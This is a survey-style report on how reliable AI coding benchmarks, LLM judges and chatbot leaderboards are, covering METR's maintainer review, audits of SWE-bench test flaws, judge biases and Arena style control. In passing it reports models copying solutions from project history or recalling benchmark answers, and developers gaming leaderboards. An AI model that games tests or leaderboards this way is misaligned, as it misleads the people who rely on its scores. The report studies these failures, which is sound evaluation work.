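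The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, where such reviews normally take place, using private copies of the projects as they were when each issue was open. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated the change's progress towards being mergeable. They knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones.

Blinding is important because some maintainers object to code simply because AI wrote it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers' reasons for flagging or closing AI-written contributions ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". METR's blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might recognise an AI model's style or remember the original fix.

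### Normalising by a human baseline

To find out how noisy the reviews were, METR included 47 of the original human-written changes. Maintainers had already merged all of these, but the reviewers accepted only about 68% of them. On average, the reviewers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most of their objections were probably minor.

An agent's changes shouldn't have to meet a standard that merged human work often fails. The study therefore divided each model's merge rate by the human one:

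normalised merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge its changes on 34%, a raw gap of 26 points. Dividing the model's merge rate by the 68% merge rate for human changes gives a normalised rate of 50%. The test score stays at 60% because all the human changes pass the tests, so the gap shrinks to 10 points.

Like a noise ceiling, this adjustment is meant to separate the raters' noise from real faults. It would be exact if reviewers accepted 68% of good changes and no bad ones, because a model with a share q of good changes would then have a merge rate of 0.68 × q, and dividing by 0.68 would give q. If reviewers also accepted some bad changes, or if some of the 47 human changes fell short of the projects' current standards, the normalised rate is too high and the true gap is larger. But if reviewers recognised some human changes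 and accepted them for that reason, the 68% baseline is too high and the study overstates the gap.

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. As a check, maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change.

### How large the gap was

On average, test scores were 24.2 points higher than normalised merge rates (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than merge rates before normalisation. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or 33% after normalisation.

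The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% human merge rate, which is considerable with only 47 changes. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 54% to 80%. Using those two values in the formula gives gaps of about 15 and 29 points, so the tests passed too many changes in either case.

The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's gap may be larger just because its reviewer was strict. When METR relaxed the criterion to count any change the reviewer thought was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the normalised scores were still only about half of the test scores.

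Reviewers rejected some changes for containing bugs or failing to solve the issue, and others for breaking code elsewhere. They rejected many only for poor quality, such as being too wordy or ignoring the project's standards. The reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its work, because many of the extra passes fell short on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models, although it passed the tests about as often as the best of them.

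Such differences can produce a ranking error as well as a level error. The study also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
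| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first in both columns, but GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and ties for last by the maintainers. This ranking is tentative because most tasks in the benchmark take between a few minutes and an hour, so the shortest horizons are extrapolations. METR treats only the overall difference in level between the columns as robust.

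There is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than normalised merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were state of the art at release, a group that excludes GPT-5, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the gap shrank over time.

A growing gap wouldn't prove that passing changes were getting worse, either, because the gap can widen without benchmark drift, as with GenEval. If the normalised merge rate stayed at 58% of the test score, roughly its average, the gap would be 17 points for a model that scored 40% and 25 points for one that scored 60%.

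### What the study leaves open

METR doesn't claim that the agents can't write mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually reads the maintainers' comments and revises the work. Better instructions or a chance to revise after feedback might fix many of the quality problems.

The reviewers also lacked the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, though they knew the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. They were told to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in the 2025 changes that passed, which favoured the agents. All the changes came from one agent setup, and better setups might have produced different results.

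The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025 and is well behind current models. Nobody seems to have published a similar blinded review with models from 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, which more than 20 open-source developers helped build from projects they maintain. It combines tests with a list of criteria, some of which are graded by an AI model. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

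These scores suggest that writing mergeable code was still hard for the leading models of mid-2026. They don't measure whether the gap has narrowed since METR's study, because Cognition chose difficult tasks. They are also proxy scores, which Lu and colleagues don't compare with blinded merge decisions. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

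One maintainer's experience with one project suggests that the quality of AI contributions has improved. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests to his project. He writes that over the past year, AI-written fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right.

Merge rates on public projects are easy to collect but rarely reflect an independent review. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) sampled 2,019 pull requests by developers who used Claude Code, a coding agent. In 95% of cases, the person who opened the pull request also merged it, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Pull requests were typically merged within half an hour of being opened. The developers' merge rate stayed flat when a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, became unavailable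 and later returned, but nearly all their changes were already being merged, so the rate had little room to rise.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Test scores can also be too low. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults that made them very difficult or impossible even for an excellent programmer.

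In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that the issue didn't mention. One task asked for an improvement to the program diagrams that pylint, a code checker, generates. The tests tried to load `get_annotation`, a function the original developer had created, so a correct solution that gave the function another name or did without it failed immediately.

Another 18.8% had tests for things the agent was never asked to do. In one case, the original pull request had fixed three problems with a mathematical function. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

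The audit targeted tasks that were hard for o3, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the flawed tasks it found number about 82, or 16% of the 500. That is more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025, and enough to distort comparisons between the best models. An agent that solved every task except these 82 would score about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

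Some models may pass faulty tasks because they remember the answers. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI.

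OpenAI retracted that recommendation on July 8, less than five months after making it, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A second review, in which five engineers examined each suspicious task, put the number of broken tasks at 249 (34.1%).

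Overly strict tests were again a major problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test expected two. Yet the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which would be impossible if no model could pass the roughly 30% of tasks that were broken. Some of those tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. On others, a model might guess the required detail or find the original answer.

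The choice of benchmark affected published rankings. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models were copying the solution from the project's history. The Decoder reports that after the company replaced it with another benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

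### How the two errors combine

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to find overly strict tests automatically. They gave two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's instructions and tests, and flagged a task only if both judges predicted that the tests would reject some reasonable correct solution. In a trial, this method flagged 89% of the tasks whose tests human audits had found too strict and 4% of the tasks known to be fine. It then flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

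The researchers then had an AI model loosen the tests of flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and regraded 2,186 failed changes from the 30 highest-scoring agents. Of these, 61% passed. Counting them as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each agent's total, or up to 12 percentage points. This probably overstates the improvement, because loosening a test can also allow incorrect code to pass. When the model had to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed changes passed.

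Stricter tests lower scores. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 19.78% of the changes that had passed now failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. Added tests can also be unfair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that added tests in 53 of the 500 tasks first had to be revised or removed because they were tied to details of the original fix.

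As with GenEval, the two errors partly cancel in a total score. They also affect METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would not have merged the changes that failed the tests. One of 27 issues was wrongly rejected, but that sample is too small to settle the matter, since the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1% to 18%. If maintainers would have merged 18% of the failed changes, the normalised gap would fall from 24 points to about 13. Strict tests could therefore account for a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

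### Is a mergeable change the same as a solved issue?

In the GenEval audit, the program and the annotators both assessed whether an image matched its prompt. The tests in SWE-bench Verified check whether a change fixes the issue without breaking anything, but METR's maintainers decided whether they would merge it, which also depends on how the code is written. If a maintainer rejects a passing change because it doesn't solve the issue, the tests wrongly passed it, whereas a rejection for poor style shows only that the tests don't measure style.

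Studies of weak tests allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap is due to incorrect code and how much to maintainers' wider demands. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing changes are wrong, and Yu and colleagues estimate about 20%. In METR's study, about 42% of passing changes were unmergeable after normalisation. If the agents and tasks were comparable, incorrect code would explain between a quarter and a half of METR's gap, and maintainers' wider demands would explain the rest. On this estimate, only part of the 24-point gap is error for someone who wants to know whether an agent can fix a bug, but the whole gap matters to a company that wants to know how much work its developers would still have to do.

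Merging is also an imperfect measure of the quality maintainers want. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that none of five agents created measurably more maintenance work per changed line than people did. These findings can both be right because the first study counted fixes per pull request, while the second measured later editing relative to the size of the change. Maintainers reversed changes by Codex about half as often as changes by people, and changes by another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often.

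## Chatbots: automated judges, crowd votes and the pull of long answers

People ask chatbots for advice, explanations and drafts. No set of tests can show whether an answer to such a request is good, so evaluators often use an automated judge to compare two answers. They have mostly checked these judges against votes from the public, but voters share some of the judges' weaknesses.

### How AlpacaEval turned comparisons into a score

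AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark of this kind, has 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into an early public chatbot, such as a request for an easy way to clean a showerhead. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe how it works. For each instruction, the model under test and a fixed baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, both write an answer. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, sees the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The score is the average of these probabilities:

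win rate = 100 × (sum of the probabilities) / 805

With only three instructions and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the win rate would be 60%. The baseline gets 50% against itself.

### What sways an automated judge

Longer answers won more often. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise but still include everything necessary, its win rate fell to 22.9%. Changing one sentence in the prompt therefore moved the same model's win rate by 41 points, though some of the detailed answers may really have been more helpful.

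Recent studies disagree about how strong this bias still is. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. That is surprisingly low, because useful answers are often longer, so even an unbiased judge should show some correlation. They used only one set of instructions for the judges and don't claim that the bias has disappeared. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how various cues change a judge's verdict and found a bias towards verbose answers in judges from 2026. Those judges weren't swayed by a claim that most people preferred one answer or by the name of a well-known model.

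A judge may also favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. Researchers test for this by showing the judge each pair in both orders. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the better of two summaries. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Many of these reversals may have been on pairs of nearly equal quality, where they do little harm.

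Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Qwen's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable (test-retest reliability of 0.992) but not valid, like those of the small judges in Tiwari's experiment.

The same judge can show little position bias on one task and strong position bias on another. In that study, which used chatbot answers, Claude Haiku 4.5's difference was only 4.1 points. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of news summaries on which the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first both times in only one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no position bias in any of the judges from 2026 that it tested.

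The usual remedy is to show the judge the answers in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of queries. This doesn't always bring the judge closer to human opinion. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied a related bias, in which a judge's score depends on the order in which its instructions list the possible scores. Balancing that order clearly improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, which involved the judges with the strongest bias.

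Some judges also prefer their own answers. This is hard to measure, because a model that often chooses its own answers may simply write better ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only pairs of answers to which two other AI models had given nearly equal scores. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of such pairs, whichever answer was shown first. When neither answer was its own, it chose a given answer in both orders 43.4% of the time, so its self-preference was about 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers by 23 points. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference.

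This method doesn't show whether a model recognises its own writing or just favours its own style, but either would distort a leaderboard. It also relies on two AI models to judge whether two answers are equally good. Human experts agreed with those judgements in 79.8% of cases, on a sample that Yang and colleagues had chosen to be difficult.

Self-preference does not necessarily change the ranking. Dubois and colleagues found that Mistral Large, as the judge, gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, whereas GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. But Mistral Large also gave the other models higher win rates, and three judges ranked all five models in the same order.

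### Holding length equal

To remove the length bias, Dubois and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a sum of terms:

P(model wins) = logistic(a + b × L + c × d)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The term a is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline, in the judge's view. L is the difference in length between the two answers, and b is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The number d describes how difficult the instruction is, and c is how much that difficulty affects the comparison. To stop extreme lengths from dominating, the formula scales the length difference:

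L = tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so an answer that is ten times too long counts only slightly more than one that is three times too long.

A program fits the formula to the judge's verdicts, sets L to zero for every instruction, and averages the predicted probabilities. This average estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

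Suppose a is −0.4, b is 1 and the model's answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the difficulty term, L is 0.76 and the predicted win rate is logistic(0.36), or 59%. Setting L to zero corrects for length and lowers the win rate to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model loses to the baseline. If the longer answers won partly because they contained more useful information, the correction would remove that advantage too.

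The correction changed the leaderboard considerably:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | none |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Snorkel's version of Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |

The Snorkel system generated 16 answers to each instruction and kept the one scored highest by a reward model, which is trained to predict preferences. Its win rate had been more than twice that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but the two were level once length was held equal. With the same adjustment, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, depending on how much detail it was asked for.

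Dubois and colleagues compared the length-corrected ranking with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with the correction, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Voters also favor long answers, so if the improvement is real, the uncorrected judge probably favored them even more than voters did.

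The length correction also created a way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. A simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. Limiting the size of the length coefficient, b, reduced this to 12.2% and barely affected the scores of models whose answers had not been manipulated. Later work found that models could achieve high win rates without giving useful answers.

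Evaluators have since turned to benchmarks with harder prompts. Norman and colleagues list WildBench, which uses difficult requests from real users, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts of the kind people enter on Chatbot Arena. Both still rely on automated judges.

### Chatbot Arena and style control

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Models face different opponents, so the site can't rank them by counting wins. Instead it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength βᵢ such that:

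P(i beats j) = logistic(βᵢ − βⱼ)

The site converts these strengths to scores. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 20 points to about 53%.

In 2024 some rankings puzzled the site's operators, then known as LMSYS. For example, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above several larger ones. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which expands the rating formula to include differences in the two answers' length and numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so a gap of 20 words counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520.

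Answer length had the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.249. The next largest was 0.031, for lists. With style held equal, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Like length control, this adjustment relies on existing comparisons, so it can't show how people would have voted on a shorter version of the same answer. LMSYS notes that an answer with step-by-step reasoning, for example, may be both longer and better. Even so, other operators have adopted the idea. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

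### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. Meta said in the announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that the score came from an "experimental chat version". Meta had released a different version to the public.

*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental version fell to fifth place under style control, and that the public version ranked 32nd when the site tested it a few days later. The operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. Willison quotes their statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

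Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the gap between the two versions. Many models also had nearly equal scores, so rank exaggerates the differences between them. Arena later added emojis and tone to the style control formula, and the experimental version dropped while Claude 3.7 rose. In Arena's data, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

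Meta had also tried out many versions before the launch. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 versions privately on the site. Some other large companies tested several, and nobody had to publish the scores of versions they didn't release. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, as the paper discloses.)

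Publishing only the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are identical, because the highest score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and received scores of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between those two. If 27 identical models each had a 95% confidence interval of about ±20 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

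Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because choosing the highest score is misleading when scores are this noisy. Its objection about the size of the effect is stronger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated the gain by simulation and gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary, and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. According to Arena, the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

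New votes would correct a lucky score, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of testing 27 versions and releasing the one whose style voters like best. Arena believes such testing helps developers find their best model, which is true only to the extent that votes measure quality.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that its policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories in the three months they monitored, and suspect that only some developers knew about the option. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. Willison objected that an earlier reply from Arena had ignored the incentive to test dozens of models and publish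 only the best score.

### When judges and voters share a bias

An automated judge can agree closely with public votes because voters and the judge favor the same superficial features. Suppose that quality and style vary independently and by the same amount across models, and that votes and the judge's scores both equal quality plus style. The judge's scores then have a correlation of 1 with the votes but only 1/√2, or about 0.71, with quality, and collecting more votes would not reveal the problem.

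Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowdworkers, experts and AI judges compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Rating each quality separately made the AI judges noticeably better at assessing factual accuracy, but the crowdworkers did not improve significantly. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and direct measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following.

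A high correlation with votes may also not hold once a model is trained on Arena data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses an automated judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would have gained human votes. The objection is fair, but it also weakens the case for using Arena-Hard as a substitute for votes. The 98.6% correlation between the Arena-Hard and Arena rankings comes from existing models and may not hold for one trained on Arena data, just as AutoRank's agreement with human raters did not hold for Shy.

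To detect a bias that automated judges and voters share, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the voters' taste, such as questions with known answers or pairs of responses that differ only in style.

### Judges against human labels across tasks and languages

Crowd votes on chatbot answers are only one kind of human judgement. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgements of 11 models with those of people on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 where people had given scores and an average Cohen's kappa of 0.28 where they had chosen categories.

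These averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on a test of picking the answer that followed an instruction, and 0.58 on a version designed to mislead judges. On one set of conversations rated for safety, it was −0.24, worse than chance. People disagreed about those conversations too, since a single rater's kappa with the combined human rating was only 0.27. For recipes, GPT-4o's correlation with the combined rating was 0.78, higher than a typical single rater's 0.65.

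Where people had given scores, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely more on surface features, as the models may also do. They warn that people and model judges can appear to agree because they have similar biases. But the datasets cover different tasks, so the experts may have had harder things to judge.

The models in JUDGE-BENCH are now old, and most of the data are in English. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) tested newer judges on answers to open-ended questions, such as a request for a news article about a new shopping complex. Sixteen models answered the same 46 questions in each of ten languages. People and automated judges rated the answers from 1 to 7 for naturalness, coherence and how well they followed the instruction.

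Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 put 95% of pairs of models in the same order as people did. For single answers to the same question, their accuracy was only 56% and 57%, counting ties. The 95% figure is partly due to easy pairs, since the average human ratings ranged from 4.27 for Mistral 7B to 6.13 for GPT-4.1. Naturalness, which separated the models most clearly for human raters, was the hardest quality for most of the judges to assess.

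Judges did worse on summaries of customer reviews written in several languages. The best judges ranked 91% of model pairs correctly, but their accuracy on single summaries was about 50%. GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost everything several of the models wrote. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the agreement on model rankings may come from incidental features of the texts rather than the qualities the judges were supposed to assess.

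Norman and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison, with about 541,000 verdicts. They used MT-Bench, where experts chose the chatbot answer they preferred, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. These are some of the kappas:

| Judge | Release | Experts' preferences (MT-Bench) | Correct answers (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 0.465 | 0.283 |
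| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 0.511 | 0.841 |

The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in some newer models that normally use it, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these judges may do better in ordinary use.

The kappas on MT-Bench are low, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% on the more usual measure, percent agreement with the experts. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, but if the three labels (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, 84.9% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.77. The likelier explanation is that the 84.9% excludes pairs the experts called ties, while kappa includes them. Much of the disagreement would then be about whether either answer was better.

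From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models became much better at identifying correct answers, but their agreement with the experts' preferences barely rose. Noise in those preferences may be one reason. Yang and colleagues cite a figure of 81% to 82% for how often people agree with each other on MT-Bench. Several judges now exceed that rate, so the benchmark has little room to show further improvement. A weak judge can also score well on it. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, ahead of GPT-5.4, but only twentieth on JudgeBench, where GPT-5.4's kappa was more than twice as high.

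## Tasks on which human raters disagree

People who compare the chatbot answers in MT-Bench agree with each other about four times in five. Experts who compare long reports or research plans agree much less often, sometimes barely more than they would by chance. When an automated score differs from one of these experts' ratings, the score may be wrong, but a second expert might also have disagreed with the first.

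### Ranking long research reports

A deep research system searches for sources and writes a report with citations to answer a question. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested the automated judge in ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for such systems that uses computer science questions from real users. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on four qualities and averages them:

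- Answer recall is how many of the points needed for a good answer the report covers. AI models draw up the list of points.
- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that the cited sources fully support.

Five experts ranked reports from six systems in sets of three, using gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts ranked each of 200 sets, which gave 600 pairs of reports to compare.

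The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs, and the judge's overall score matched the experts' verdicts 51.6% of the time. Both figures are low partly because there were three possible verdicts (a preference for either report, or a tie). Random guessing would match about a third of the time if all three were equally common.

Hwang and colleagues correctly conclude that the judge agrees with experts about as often as the experts agree with each other, but the judge could have done better. The experts agreed on 55% of pairs. On the other 45%, the judge could match at most one of them, so its highest possible agreement rate was 55% plus half of 45%, or 77.5%. When the experts agreed, the judge matched their verdict only 62.4% of the time. A third expert wouldn't have matched it every time either, but the study had only two experts per pair, so we don't know how often a third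 would have.

For whole systems, Kendall's τ between the judge's ranking and the experts' was 0.40. It rose to 0.70 when the researchers left out Elicit, which the experts ranked lower than the judge did. The researchers suspect that converting all the reports to one format made Elicit's look worse. They may be right, but leaving out the system that causes the most disagreement would improve almost any judge's result. Agreement with experts on single pairs stayed between 51% and 58% when other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, served as the judge.

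### Asking people and the judge the same question

Two smaller tests varied how well the experts knew the topics. In the first, four "near-experts" each judged reports on five questions close to their own field. In the second, five "deep experts" each wrote five questions on a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The judge's overall score matched the near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs and the deep experts' on 57.3% of 75 pairs.

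Hwang and colleagues infer that AI judges can stand in for a general researcher but not for a specialist. The samples are too small to support this inference. The results of the two tests differ by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to +24. The tests also used different questions, and one of the systems was different.

The more convincing result comes from asking the experts to rate the four qualities separately. The table gives the percentage of report pairs on which each of the judge's scores matched the experts' overall preference, followed by the percentage on which it matched their ratings of the same quality.

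| Judge's score | Near-experts, overall preference | Near-experts, same quality | Deep experts, overall preference | Deep experts, same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0 | 58.3 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Answer relevance | 31.7 | 43.3 | 22.7 | 54.7 |
| Citation precision | 53.3 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Citation recall | 43.3 | 63.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

Agreement on answer recall more than doubled. Suppose a report covers every important point but supports few of them with sources. The judge gives it a high score for answer recall, and an expert who cares most about sources ranks it last. The comparison counts this as a disagreement, although neither has made a mistake. The experts did have different priorities. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and recall, while another's depended much more on citation recall and relevance.

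Citation precision barely changed, and for near-experts it fell slightly. One reason is that the experts had chosen five to eight central claims to check, while the judge chose its own. When both checked the same claims, agreement reached 75% for citation precision and 69% for citation recall. The judge was usually more lenient, an ordinary level error that became visible only after people and the judge answered the same question about the same claims.

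### Choosing between research proposals

Nobody can check the value of a research proposal against sources, because it depends on work that hasn't happened yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can predict which proposals experienced AI safety researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't cover. For each question, four of the ten participating researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

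Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement, which was 49% afterwards. These comparisons were always with researchers from the other pair. But when researchers said after the discussion that they were strongly confident, others agreed with them 68% of the time.

The benchmark therefore keeps only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident in their preference and had scored the two at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs. The researcher's preference serves as the correct answer, and other researchers' scores agreed with it 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

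With so few pairs, both figures are uncertain. The standard error of a proportion p over n pairs is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

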